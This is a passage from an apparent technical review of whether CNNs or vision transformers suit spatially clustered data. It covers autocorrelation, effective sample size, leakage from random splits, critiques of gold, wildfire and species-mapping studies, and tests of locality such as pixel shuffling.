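$$\mathrm{softmax}(Q)\,\bigl(\mathrm{softmax}(K)^{T}\,V\bigr)$$

The first softmax normalises each token's query, and the second normalises each key feature over all tokens. The product in brackets is a short list of summaries of the whole image, and each token's output is a weighted mixture of them. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens.

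Ligensa and colleagues compared this form of global attention with attention in windows of 7 by 7 tokens. Global attention was clearly more accurate, and the difference can't come from resolution because both versions used patches one pixel wide. The best network's mean error for vegetation above 5 metres was 3.84 metres, compared with 4.62 metres for SegFormer, an established transformer that starts from patches 4 pixels wide.

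This is the clearest evidence in the three studies that distant context itself helps, but it comes from a network trained on hundreds of thousands of images. The network also downsamples and has a 3 by 3 convolution in every block, so attention doesn't have to supply the local structure. Each token receives only summaries of the image, so the useful context may be general, such as the type of forest or the haze that day, rather than particular distant pixels.

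### When distant context is worth having

Distant context can improve a prediction only if the nearby pixels aren't enough to determine the label. They are usually enough for a compact bright spot in the brain, but not for a patch of grey tissue in the abdomen. The context also has to relate to the target in the same way across examples. The liver is consistently on the same side of the spine, so a network can learn this relationship from a few hundred scans, especially if it encodes positions as offsets.

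Wider context also uses memory that could go towards higher resolution. If a lesion is smaller than a token, it makes more sense to use that memory for smaller tokens than for a wider view. Coarse views around a detailed centre, as in ε-SegFormer, are a compromise for targets that need both context and resolution.

A practitioner can check whether distant context matters before choosing a transformer by training a CNN twice, once on full crops and once on crops half as wide. The CNN should be strong, because on the kidney data the smaller crop lowered the score of ResEnc L by only 2 points but that of the original nnU-Net by 35. If the score doesn't fall much, as with hearts and brain metastases, a network that uses more distant context is unlikely to help. If it does, distant context is useful, and the next step is to compare a CNN with a larger receptive field against a transformer with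 fine tokens and relative positions.

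## When the training samples are clustered on a map

Training examples cut from the same map often share pixels, unlike scans of different patients, and even examples a kilometre apart may share a rock type, a fault or a patch of weather. This complicates comparisons between CNNs and transformers because both networks learn from less information than the number of examples suggests, and a careless test can give them high scores for memorising places instead of recognising patterns.

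### Measuring how alike nearby places are

Spatial autocorrelation is the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. A common measure, Moran's I, compares each place with its neighbours:

$$I = \frac{n}{W}\;\frac{\sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,(z_i - \bar z)(z_j - \bar z)}{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2}$$

Here $z_i$ is the value at place $i$, $\bar z$ is the mean of all $n$ values, $w_{ij}$ is 1 if places $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of all $w_{ij}$. The measure is positive if neighbours tend to lie on the same side of the mean and negative if they tend to lie on opposite sides. Without autocorrelation, its expected value is $-1/(n-1)$, which is just below zero for large $n$.

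Suppose a company drills six holes in a line and records 1 for gold and 0 for none. The results 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 give $I = 0.6$, because four of the five neighbouring pairs agree. The results 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 give $I = -1$, although three holes still contain gold.

Moran's I gives a single number for one definition of "neighbour". The variogram shows how similarity changes with the distance $h$ between two places:

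$$\gamma(h) = \frac{1}{2\,|N(h)|} \sum_{(i,j) \in N(h)} (z_i - z_j)^2$$

where $N(h)$ is the set of pairs about $h$ apart. Typically, $\gamma$ is small at short distances, then rises and levels off. The distance at which it levels off is the range, and pairs further apart than this are no more alike than pairs chosen at random. (The range also gives a scale for judging a network's receptive field.) If the values have variance $s^2$ and the correlation at distance $h$ is $\rho(h)$, then $\gamma(h) = s^2\,(1 - \rho(h))$, so the correlation is 0.5 where the variogram has reached half its final height.

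### What a cluster of samples is worth

The effective sample size is the number of independent examples that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. Suppose $n$ samples come in clusters of $m$. Each sample has variance $s^2$, two samples from the same cluster have correlation $\rho$, and samples from different clusters are independent. The variance of the mean adds up $n$ variances and $n(m-1)$ covariances within clusters:

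$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar z) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[\,n s^2 + n(m-1)\rho s^2\,\right] = \frac{s^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr)$$

The mean of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent samples would have variance $s^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

For 1,000 samples in 20 clusters of 50, with $\rho = 0.5$, the result is $1{,}000/25.5$, or about 39. Further sampling in the same places hardly raises it:

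| Samples added | Total samples | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 39 |
| 50 more in each of the same 20 places | 2,000 | 40 |
| One in each of 20 new places | 1,020 | 59 |
| 50 in each of 20 new places | 2,000 | 78 |

(The third row assumes that the estimate gives the isolated samples more weight than the clustered ones.)

The formula is exact only for estimating a mean. A network learns many features at once, each with its own correlation, so 39 is a rough guide to how little it may learn from the 1,000 samples. Clustering can make an apparently large dataset effectively small, and a CNN's assumptions help more when data is limited. It doesn't favour either architecture directly, because both networks train on the same samples. Mori and Weber analysed a different kind of correlation, between positions within one input rather than between examples.

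The test set has an effective sample size too. An accuracy of 79% on 1,000 independent test samples has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. If the errors are as strongly clustered as in the example, the standard error is 6.5 points, so a five-point difference between two networks could easily be chance. (Testing both networks on the same samples cancels some of this noise.)

### Near-copies in the test set

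A random split assigns each sample to training or testing regardless of its location. If 80% of the 1,000 samples go to training, each test sample has about 40 training samples from its own cluster.

In an extreme case, all samples from one place have the same label, and nothing in the inputs predicts the labels of other places. A model that copies the label of the most similar training sample would score close to 100% on the random test set but no better than chance in a new place. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test labels reaches the model through its training data.

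Leakage can inflate scores and change which of two networks ranks higher. A network that can memorise many individual places gains more from a random split than one that can't, and the gain disappears in a new region.

Blocked cross-validation prevents this by dividing the map into blocks at least as wide as the variogram's range and holding out each group of blocks in turn for testing. Samples on opposite sides of a block border can still be close together, so discarding the samples in a strip between training and test blocks helps. If the inputs are patches, the strip must also be wide enough that patches on opposite sides don't overlap.

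Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, recommend blocking wherever samples depend on one another. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) show how much blocking can change a result in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict forest biomass in central Africa. The model appeared to explain more than half of the variation in biomass in an ordinary random test, but almost none in spatial tests.

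Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argue the opposite in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. If the finished map covers the same region as the samples, many of its points lie close to a sample. Spatial cross-validation measures errors only far from the samples, so it makes the map look worse than it is. In their biomass experiment, random cross-validation was less biased than spatial cross-validation. Both did poorly on strongly clustered samples, but spatial cross-validation did worse. They recommend choosing test locations at random from the whole map, which gives an unbiased estimate without any assumption about autocorrelation.

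Roberts and colleagues also warn that blocking can remove a whole type of environment from the training data and so force the model to extrapolate. Much of the disagreement is therefore about where the predictions will be used. *Nearest neighbour distance matching Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for map validation* (Milà, Mateu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a compromise that holds out data so that the distances from test points to training points match those from prediction locations to samples. An exploration company filling gaps between its drill holes needs a test at short distances, while one looking for gold in an undrilled district needs a blocked test and should also use that test to choose its architecture.

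### Over 100,000 patches from 6,028 gold occurrences

*CNN and Transformer-Based Mineral Prospectivity Mapping for Gold Exploration* (Tang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares a CNN with a ViT in the Yilgarn Craton, a region of very old rock in Western Australia. The training area spans 16 map sheets and 42,857 square kilometres, and contains 6,028 recorded gold occurrences. The networks receive seven map layers: bedrock type, closeness to faults, closeness to rock boundaries, fault density, gravity, magnetism and natural radioactivity.

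They resampled every layer to 5-metre pixels and cut out patches of 28 by 28 pixels with a sliding window. This produced more than 100,000 patches, half mineralised and half barren. They used 70% for training and 30% for validation. The CNN reached 79.3% accuracy and the ViT 74.0%.

The sliding window added many patches but little information. A window that moves by seven pixels, for example, keeps three quarters of its previous contents. If half of 100,000 patches contain gold, there are about eight for each gold occurrence. If patches of the same occurrence have a correlation of 0.9, the 50,000 mineralised patches would hold about as much information as 6,600 independent ones. The true figure is probably much lower, because gold occurrences cluster along faults.

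Tang and colleagues give the proportions of the split but do not say whether it was random or blocked. If it was random, almost every mineralised validation patch had a near-copy in the training set, because each occurrence has eight patches and the chance that the other seven were all left out of it is $0.3^7$, or about 0.02%. If whole map sheets were held out, this problem would not arise. Without knowing how the data were split, readers cannot treat either accuracy as a reliable estimate for new ground. Tang and colleagues take the small gap between training and validation accuracy as a sign of minimal overfitting, but a random split of overlapping patches would also produce a small gap.

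The bedrock layer is a second, smaller source of leakage. Its values reflect how much gold each rock type contains, and Tang and colleagues calculated them from all 6,028 occurrences, including those used for validation. Because there are only 13 rock types, this probably made little difference.

Leakage affects both networks, so it doesn't by itself explain the CNN's 5.3-point lead. But the networks also differ in ways unrelated to locality or weight sharing. The CNN has two convolutional layers and about 6,700 weights. The projection that creates the ViT's tokens, which have length 768, has about 264,000 weights, 39 times as many as the whole CNN. Each standard transformer layer of that width adds about 7.1 million more.

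The training methods also differed. The CNN used Adam and the ViT used stochastic gradient descent, which may have put the ViT at a disadvantage. Cagnetta and colleagues' transformer learned more slowly with plain gradient descent than with Adam. The size of the CNN's lead is uncertain too, because validation accuracy ranged from 75.0% to 79.3% for the CNN and from 72.5% to 74.0% for the ViT, and the quoted lead compares the top of each range.

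A simple rule based on bedrock alone might do almost as well as the ViT. Granite, gneiss and shale cover 62% of the training area but contain only 17% of the gold occurrences. A rule that predicts gold everywhere except on these three rock types would correctly classify 83% of the mineralised patches and, if the barren patches are spread evenly over the area, 62% of the barren ones, for an accuracy of 72.5%. The ViT may therefore have reached its 74.0% while recognising very little spatial pattern.

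### Did global attention find Sandstone North?

Tang and colleagues then applied both networks to the Sandstone Greenstone Belt, which lies outside all 16 training sheets. This amounts to a blocked test with one held-out region, so it shows better than the 70:30 split how the networks perform in new areas. The table gives the predicted probability of gold at nine known deposits.

| Deposit | CNN | ViT |
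|---|---|---|
| Sandstone North | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Oroya | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Hacks | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Bulchina | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Shillington | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Two Mile Hill | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Havilah | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Lord Henry | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Lord Nelson | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The largest difference is at Sandstone North. Tang and colleagues attribute the ViT's success there to global attention, which they think gives it an advantage where training data are sparse.

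The size of the patches makes this explanation unlikely. Each patch is 140 metres wide, and the ViT divides it into 16 tokens, each 35 metres wide. "Global" attention can therefore relate only points within the same 140-metre square. The CNN covers nearly the same area, because its final layer combines information from 25 of the 28 rows and columns.

Attention also has little to relate within a patch. The gravity data have a resolution of 400 metres, so a patch covers about an eighth of one gravity cell. The magnetic and radiometric data have a resolution of 80 metres, so a patch is less than two of their cells wide. Fault density is averaged over a circle with a radius of 800 metres and hardly changes across a patch. The two closeness layers fall from 1 to 0 over 10 kilometres, so they vary by at most 0.02 within a patch. Apart from an occasional rock boundary, a patch has nearly the same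 seven values at all 784 pixels.

An independent survey found a gold anomaly 6 kilometres long at Sandstone North, which Tang and colleagues cite in support of the ViT's prediction. The survey suggests the prediction was right, but the ViT couldn't have detected the anomaly as a pattern, because the anomaly is 43 times as long as a patch and none of the seven layers records the gold content of soil or rock.

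Sparse training data don't distinguish Sandstone North from the other deposits either, since the whole belt lay outside the training area. At Hacks, the CNN's probability was 0.42 higher than the ViT's. Across the nine deposits, the ViT's average probability was 0.08 higher, with a standard error of 0.09 even if the deposits were independent. Both networks also missed a tenth deposit, Bull Oak. Higher probabilities at known deposits are useful only if barren ground gets lower ones, which can't be checked from the deposits alone.

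A direct test would be to train the ViT several times, with and without attention between patches, and check whether Sandstone North still scored about 0.82. If that score varied between runs with the same design, chance would be the simplest explanation.

Geologists have reasons to want wider context. Hao and Xiong, in *Considering mineralization local-global geological features*, propose transformers for learning associations between features in the same mineral system that are "hundreds of kilometers away" from each other. A network can learn such associations only if its input covers both features. At 5 metres per pixel, a square input 100 kilometres wide would have 20,000 pixels on each side, so a practical model would need coarser pixels or several views at different scales.

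Transformers have also outperformed CNNs in mineral exploration. *Vision Transformer Based 3D Mineral Prospectivity Modeling for Deep Concealed Ore Bodies* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a three-dimensional ViT had higher accuracy, recall and F1 than a three-dimensional CNN in the Shizishan ore field in eastern China. The ViT's AUROC was 0.96. All the data come from that one field, where neighbouring blocks of rock are alike, so the result is evidence of how well the models predict within it, not how well they would find ore in another field.

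When few deposits are known, transformers can also be pretrained on unlabelled maps. In *GFM4MPM*, Daruna, Zadorozhnyy and colleagues (2024) hide about 75% of each map patch and train a ViT to reconstruct the hidden parts, which requires no deposit labels. A small classifier then learns from the labelled examples. They report that this pretraining improved predictions for lead and zinc deposits in North America and Australia. Pretraining can teach the ViT how geological layers vary in space, but it doesn't increase the number of independent deposits.

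They also question how such studies choose their barren examples, because a place without a recorded deposit may be unexplored. Before drawing barren examples, they therefore exclude the 5 to 10% of unlabelled places that most resemble known deposits.

### Active fires in Landsat images

In satellite images of active fires, the burning pixels are sparse and clustered. Agarwal, Gearon and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Fires from Space*, trained two transformer-based networks and a U-Net on about 150,000 Landsat-8 images and tested them on 9,044 other, hand-labelled images. According to their abstract, a vision transformer beat the CNN published with the dataset, but their own U-Net did best.

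The measures need some care here. Precision is the share of predicted fire pixels that are really fire, and recall is the share of real fire pixels that the network finds. The F-score combines them and, for a single pooled count of pixels, equals the Dice score. It then determines the intersection over union (IoU) as well:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{F}{2 - F}$$

The published U-Net's figures follow this formula, but Agarwal and colleagues' own do not.

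| Network | Type | F-score | Reported IoU | IoU implied by F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published U-Net, 10 channels | CNN | 94.2 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Agarwal and colleagues' U-Net | CNN | 93.7 | 93.6 | 88.1 |
| Swin-Unet | Windowed attention | 90.2 | 89.9 | 82.2 |
| TransUNet | CNN and ViT combined | 87.7 | 87.5 | 78.0 |

Swin-Unet beat the published U-Net by 0.9 points in IoU but trailed it by 4 points in F-score. This is most likely because the two groups averaged IoU differently, in which case Swin-Unet's IoU lead comes from the difference in averaging. The new U-Net's 4.6-point lead over the published one is doubtful for the same reason.

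Agarwal and colleagues' comparison of their own networks is more informative about architecture, because it used the same data, loss function and measures for each. Their U-Net beat Swin-Unet by 3.4 points in F-score and 3.7 in reported IoU. But they suspect that pretraining on ordinary photographs hurt Swin-Unet, and their U-Net also used dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels to cover a wider area. They didn't test either explanation.

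This dataset is not small, at 150,000 images, but clustering may reduce its effective size. A full Landsat scene is about 7,600 pixels wide and yields roughly 840 images of 256 by 256 pixels, so the 9,044 test images could come from as few as 11 scenes. Differences of a point or less may therefore not carry over to other fires.

Kovaleski, Premebida and Paulo (2026), in *Scale-based Approach for Active Wildfire Segmentation on Satellite Imagery*, deliberately split their data by fire size. They trained on about 12,000 images in which no connected group of fire pixels was larger than 16 pixels (0.02% of a 256 by 256 image), then tested on about 400 images with larger fires. The table shows results on the larger fires, averaged over five training runs, with red, near-infrared and two short-wave infrared channels as input.

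| Network | Type | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | CNN | 88.5 | 99.0 | 93.4 |
| SegFormer | Transformer | 85.7 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| DeepLabV3+ | CNN | 73.5 | 58.8 | 65.3 |

The U-Net also did best on small fires and on a random mixture of fire sizes. But its lead over DeepLabV3+, the other CNN, is more than three times its lead over SegFormer, so convolution alone can't explain the ranking. Resolution may matter more. Kovaleski and colleagues attribute the U-Net's success to its skip connections, which preserve fine detail. DeepLabV3+ reduces the image to one position for every 16 by 16 pixels before its decoder restores some of the detail.

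Most of the U-Net's lead over SegFormer is in recall, and part of it may come from the loss function. Kovaleski and colleagues describe weighting the loss to compensate for the rarity of fire pixels, but only for the U-Net. Such weighting makes a network predict fire more often, which raises recall but usually lowers precision. The U-Net's precision was also higher, so the weighting probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

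Neither of their splits separates training and test images by location. An image of a large fire could go to the test set while a neighbouring image, with a few small outlying fires, goes to the training set. The size-based split tests whether a network can handle larger fires than it trained on, but it doesn't rule out leakage between neighbouring images.

### Species with few recorded sightings

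Species distribution models use maps of climate, terrain and vegetation to predict where a plant or animal lives. Their training data are often sparse and clustered, because rare species have few records and people tend to record wildlife near roads and towns.

*Convolutional neural networks outperform all other existing species distribution models* (Anand, Deneu and Radeloff) compared CNNs with established methods on 225 species. These methods included Maxent, which estimates a species' preferences from the conditions at recorded sites, and ensembles of several models. With augmented training data, the CNNs had a median AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.74 for the ensembles. The difference was larger for species with fewer than 30 recorded occurrences (0.75 compared with 0.68).

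This supports the idea that a CNN can be useful with very few labels, but it isn't evidence that CNNs beat transformers, because none of the named competing methods was a transformer. Most established methods use the conditions at a single point or a local average, whereas the CNN receives a map of the surroundings. Anand and colleagues attribute its advantage to that spatial context, which a ViT given the same maps would also have.

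*Convolutional neural networks improve species distribution modelling by capturing the spatial structure* tests the value of spatial context by comparing two networks with the same architecture, one given maps of the surroundings and the other only the values at a point. The network with maps was more accurate, so the surroundings contained useful information. Methods based on decision trees did better than the CNN for the most common species but worse for the less common ones.

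The advantage doesn't appear in every comparison. *The Performance and Potential of Deep Learning for Predicting Species Distributions* covers 2,299 animal species at one-kilometre resolution. On average, a CNN given map patches and a simpler network given point values only matched Maxent and random forests. Differences in species, resolution and test design could all contribute to the disagreement with Anand and colleagues.

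When records are clustered, the choice of test matters especially for rare species. If 25 sightings of a bird come from three nature reserves, a random split will usually put every reserve in both the training and test sets. A model could then score well by recognising the reserves' surroundings, without learning what habitat the bird needs. A CNN receives more of those surroundings than a model that uses single points. Holding out one reserve at a time would remove this advantage, though with only three reserves the result would be very uncertain. To find out whether convolution itself helps, the experimenter would also have to give a transformer the same maps and test it on the same reserves.

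## Measuring whether the data have the structure that convolution assumes

A researcher can often check whether data suit convolution before comparing architectures. Locality helps a CNN only if the label depends on small neighbourhoods. Checking the inputs alone isn't enough, because neighbouring pixels are alike in most images and maps, and that similarity doesn't guarantee that the label depends on small neighbourhoods.

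A useful test has to involve the label, because correlation between neighbouring pixels does not show whether a few patches are enough to predict it. In a drawing of a maze, neighbouring pixels are alike because walls and paths are several pixels wide, but a few patches are rarely enough to solve the maze, as *Chain-of-Sketch* (2024) points out. In the planted-pattern task, the pixels are almost uncorrelated, but the label depends on a single patch.

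### How much context the label needs

The simplest test is to train the same network on crops of increasing width, centred on the target, and find the width at which test accuracy stops rising. Small filters suit the data if accuracy levels off at a small width, but distant context matters if accuracy keeps rising up to the full width.

The best-known version of this test limits the network's receptive field instead of cropping the image. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, replaced most of the 3 by 3 filters in ResNet-50 with 1 by 1 filters. In the resulting network, BagNet, each unit in the last layer depends only on a square of the image 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. BagNet scores each square separately for every class and averages the scores, so it can't use how the squares are arranged.

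On ImageNet photographs 224 pixels wide, BagNet's five best guesses included the correct class for 80.5% of images when it used 17-pixel squares and 87.6% when it used 33-pixel squares. VGG-16, which can combine information from the whole photograph, reached 90.1%. Brendel and Bethge suggest using BagNets to find a lower bound on the accuracy possible at each scale, since another network might extract more from the same squares. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* applies a version of BagNet to early diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that causes small lesions.

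A network can classify images accurately from small squares without recognising the object. BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the person holding it. High accuracy from small squares also doesn't prove that CNNs rely on texture, because a square 33 pixels wide can also contain a shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and found that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. Models for satellite images relied more on texture.

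*Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026) applies the test to 784 field locations, with windows from 1 to 7 satellite pixels wide. All windows come from the same 7 by 7 patches and share one train-test split, so the errors can be compared location by location. Only widening the window from one pixel to 3 by 3 gave a significant improvement. Even that improvement may not come from context, because the recorded positions are slightly inaccurate and a wider window is more likely to contain the true location.

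An average curve can hide differences between classes. In *The role of spatial context and multitask learning* (2026), which classifies crops in satellite images, patch size made little difference for winter wheat and rye, but larger patches improved the results for maize and soy. A curve can also level off and then rise again. For topsoil, *Contextual spatial modelling in the horizontal and vertical domains* reports that small and intermediate scales did not improve accuracy but large ones did.

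Backgrounds can make the label look more local than it is. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) describes CNNs trained on whole farm photographs and tested on patches that showed mostly background. Average accuracy fell from 92.2% to 91.1% on the WeedCrop dataset and from 93.4% to 70.2% on OpenSprayer. On WeedCrop, even narrow image crops would probably give high accuracy, but because of the soil or lighting rather than the plants. Training on image crops that exclude the target is a useful check. If accuracy is just as high, the network doesn't need the target.

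On maps, this test needs blocked cross-validation, because wider crops overlap more with those of nearby training samples. The input size should also stay constant. Deneu, Servajean and colleagues (2021), in *Convolutional neural networks improve species distribution modelling*, kept the inputs to their point-value network at 64 by 64 pixels but filled each map layer with its central value. But they split their plant records at random, so part of the benefit they found from including the surroundings may come from the network recognising places.

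### Shuffling the pixels

Another test is to apply the same random reordering of pixels to every training and test image, then retrain the network from scratch. The images keep all their information, but pixels that were adjacent end up far apart. A fully connected network performs as well as before because it starts out treating all positions alike, but a CNN loses the accuracy it had gained from adjacency.

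Ivan (2019) ran this test in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* with a CNN similar to VGG-16 and an FCN made of the CNN's last layers. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | CNN, original | CNN, shuffled | FCN, original | FCN, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.5 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 94.3 | 89.6 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9 | 57.3 | 59.3 | 59.3 |

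On MNIST, the CNN's error rate rose from 0.5% to 1.8%, a factor of 3.6, compared with a factor of 3.8 on CIFAR-10. The accuracy loss of only 1.3 points on MNIST therefore doesn't show that adjacency matters little there, because on an easy task the relative change in error rate is more informative than the change in accuracy.

The test doesn't separate the effects of locality and weight sharing. After the shuffle, the same edge produces a different arrangement of pixels at each position, so a shared filter can't detect it everywhere. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this loss of weight sharing explains why shuffling harms a ViT much more than using single pixels as tokens does.

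The effect on a ViT depends on how the shuffle relates to its patches. The table shows the expected effects on a ViT trained from scratch with learned positional embeddings.

| Shuffle, the same in every image | CNN | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Whole patches change places | Worse | Unchanged |
| Pixels move within patches, in the same way in every patch | Worse | Unchanged |
| Pixels move within patches, differently in each patch | Worse | Worse |
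| Pixels move between patches | Worse | Worse |

Reordering whole patches, as Jelassi and colleagues did, has no effect because each patch just starts with a different random position embedding. If the pixels move in the same way within every patch, the projection that creates the tokens can learn its weights in the new order. If they move differently in each patch, one shared projection no longer suits all patches. Moving pixels between patches also fills each token with unrelated pixels.

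These predictions assume that any random cropping or flipping happens before the shuffle. They don't hold for pretrained weights, rotary position encoding or tokens built by several convolutions.

*MLP-Mixer* (2021) confirms the pattern for a related network that also cuts images into patches but mixes them with fixed learned weights instead of attention. Reordering the patches and shuffling the pixels the same way within each patch did not change the network's accuracy but made a ResNet much less accurate. Shuffling pixels across the whole image lowered accuracy by about 45% for Mixer and 75% for the ResNet.

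A partial shuffle can miss a strong dependence on adjacency. When Nguyen and colleagues swapped 10,000 pairs of pixels, about 40% of all pairs, their ViT lost only 2.3 points on ImageNet. With 20,000 swaps it lost 5.3 points, compared with about 25 when almost every pixel moved. Presumably the picture stays recognisable as long as a fifth of its pixels remain in place.

### Moving the signal

Weight sharing assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A researcher can test this by training a network on examples with the signal in the left half of the input, then testing it on examples with the signal in the right half. If the network does about as well on these as on new left-half examples, the assumption fits the data. The assumption would fit chest X-rays less well, because a large shadow on the heart's side is normal but the same shadow on the other side could indicate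 disease.

A poor result may reflect the network rather than the data. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) describes an experiment that divided a canvas into nine areas and trained a CNN on characters from only two classes in each. The CNN did not generalise to characters in areas where it had seen only other characters. The data did not cause this failure, because a character has the same meaning in every area. The CNN may have learned to use position, since in training the area alone narrowed the answer to two classes.

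The test therefore works best with the same mix of classes in both halves and a CNN that averages its last feature map over all positions. A second network, trained on right-half examples, shows whether the task is equally learnable in that half. If it is, but the first network fails on right-half examples, the pattern probably differs between the halves.

The test also needs real examples from both halves. Shifting an image artificially and keeping its label assumes that a pattern means the same thing in both halves, so it tests only the network. On a map, the two halves may differ in geology or climate, which could lower accuracy even if that assumption is true.

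### Comparing correlation range with the receptive field

Researchers can calculate the variogram's range for the labels and for the inputs. They can also measure the distance over which the label at one place correlates with the input at another. This distance is the most relevant of the three to a CNN, because it involves both label and input.

A range is a radius, whereas a receptive field is a width. To cover a range $r$ on every side of the target with pixels of width $p$, the receptive field must be at least

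$$\frac{2r}{p} + 1$$

pixels wide. A wider field isn't necessarily a mismatch, because a deep CNN gives most weight to the centre. A narrower one prevents the network from using some of the relevant context.

Behrens, Viscarra Rossel and colleagues (2019), in *The relevant range of scales for multi-scale contextual spatial modelling*, compared the variogram with a context-size test on four soil datasets of 155 to 342 samples. They gave a random forest increasingly coarse terrain maps, doubling the pixel width at each step, until accuracy stopped improving. By their conversion between the two scales, the variogram range of the soil property was too short by about two steps on average, or a factor of four. In one dataset, the longest range in any direction was more than twice the range calculated for all directions together. The variogram gives a quick first estimate, but a context-size test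 should extend well beyond that range.

Correlation can also miss a local pattern completely. Suppose every pixel is black or white with equal probability, independently of the others, and the label is 1 if two particular neighbours match and 0 otherwise. Neither pixel is correlated with the label, even though the two together determine it.

### A worked example

Suppose an exploration company has drilled 600 holes and wants to predict gold from a magnetic map with 50-metre pixels. All numbers in this example are invented. The company trains a small CNN on crops of different widths and uses blocked cross-validation:

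| Crop width, pixels | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 66% | 72% | 78% | 78% | 77% |

Accuracy stops rising at 9 pixels, or 450 metres. The one-point drop at 33 pixels could be noise, because the standard error is 1.7 points even if the holes are independent.

The company then shuffles the pixels of the 9-pixel crops in the same way for every hole. The CNN's accuracy falls from 78% to 68%, while an FCN scores 67% with or without the shuffle. Of the 18 points that the surrounding pixels had added to the single-pixel result, ten depended on adjacency and eight came from information that the CNN could use in any fixed order.

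The company finds that magnetic readings stay correlated with one another over 1,500 metres, but with gold over only 200 metres. The first range corresponds to a receptive field of 61 pixels and the second to 9 pixels, which agrees with the context-size test. Four layers of 3 by 3 filters without downsampling would cover 9 pixels.

These results support locality but don't test weight sharing. Every crop is centred on a drill hole, so the relevant pattern may always appear in the same place. If it does, an LCN could learn it just as well as a CNN could.

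### The entanglement criterion

Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?*, use a measure from quantum physics that combines inputs and labels. They split the $N$ positions of an input into a block of neighbours and the rest. They do this for each half of the input, each quarter, and so on down to single positions.

Each position has a few features, and the label is $+1$ or $-1$. For every way of choosing one feature per position, multiply the chosen features and the label together and average the result over all examples. These averages fill a table with a row for each choice inside the block and a column for each choice outside it. Any such table is a sum of simpler tables, each the product of one column and one row, with weights $\sigma_i$ (the singular values). The entanglement is

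$$-\sum_i \rho_i \ln \rho_i, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Entanglement is zero if one product is enough and $\ln m$ if $m$ products have equal weight. With respect to the label, a block with low entanglement interacts little with the rest of the input. If the block and the rest of the input are independent given the label, the entanglement is at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Cohen and Shashua's separation rank measures a similar interaction in the function a network computes, whereas entanglement measures it in the data.

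The theorem concerns a network that combines neighbouring positions in pairs, then pairs of pairs, with $R$ channels in each hidden layer. Let $\varepsilon$ measure how far the best such network falls short of the ideal classifier. For $\varepsilon$ to be close to zero, no block can have an entanglement much above $\ln R$. Conversely, Alexander and colleagues guarantee a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$ if the entanglement of every block is at most

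$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{8N-12}\,\ln R$$

The two conditions are far apart. With 1,024 positions, 100 channels and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the guarantee requires an entanglement below about 0.000006, whereas $\ln R$ is 4.6. The theorem also concerns a network that multiplies values instead of setting negative ones to zero. It describes what the best weights could achieve, not how many examples training needs to find them.

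Experiments with ordinary networks support the general idea. Randomly swapping features in recordings of spoken words and in CIFAR-10 images raised the data's entanglement and lowered the accuracy of CNNs. Alexander and colleagues then tried to undo these effects by reordering the features. Minimising entanglement directly takes too much computation, so their algorithm instead splits the features into two equal groups that minimise the sum of the absolute correlations between features in different groups. It then splits each group in the same way until only single features remain.

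The table gives the CNN's accuracy in per cent. The last three datasets are tabular, and their columns have no natural order. XGBoost is a standard method based on decision trees.

| Dataset | Random order | Rearranged | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken words | 5.5 | 18.0 | 59.8 in the original order |
| dna | 82.5 | 91.2 | 96 with XGBoost |
| semeion | 77.7 | 80.0 | 91 with XGBoost |
| isolet | 91.0 | 92.5 | 95.2 with XGBoost |

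On shuffled CIFAR-10 images, rearranging the features raised accuracy from 35.1% to 38.2%. On spoken words, it recovered only 23% of the accuracy the CNN had lost. Alexander and colleagues suspect their theory leaves out other useful properties of the data, such as translation invariance. A shared filter needs a pattern to have the same internal order in every block, and putting correlated features in the same block doesn't ensure this.

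The algorithm also ignores the labels. Its correlation measure had a correlation of 0.974 with entanglement on the spoken-word datasets, but those datasets differed only in how thoroughly their features had been shuffled. For a set of mazes, the measure would be the same whether the label depended on a path through the whole maze or on the colour of one corner.

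## Controlled comparisons that isolate the architecture's assumptions

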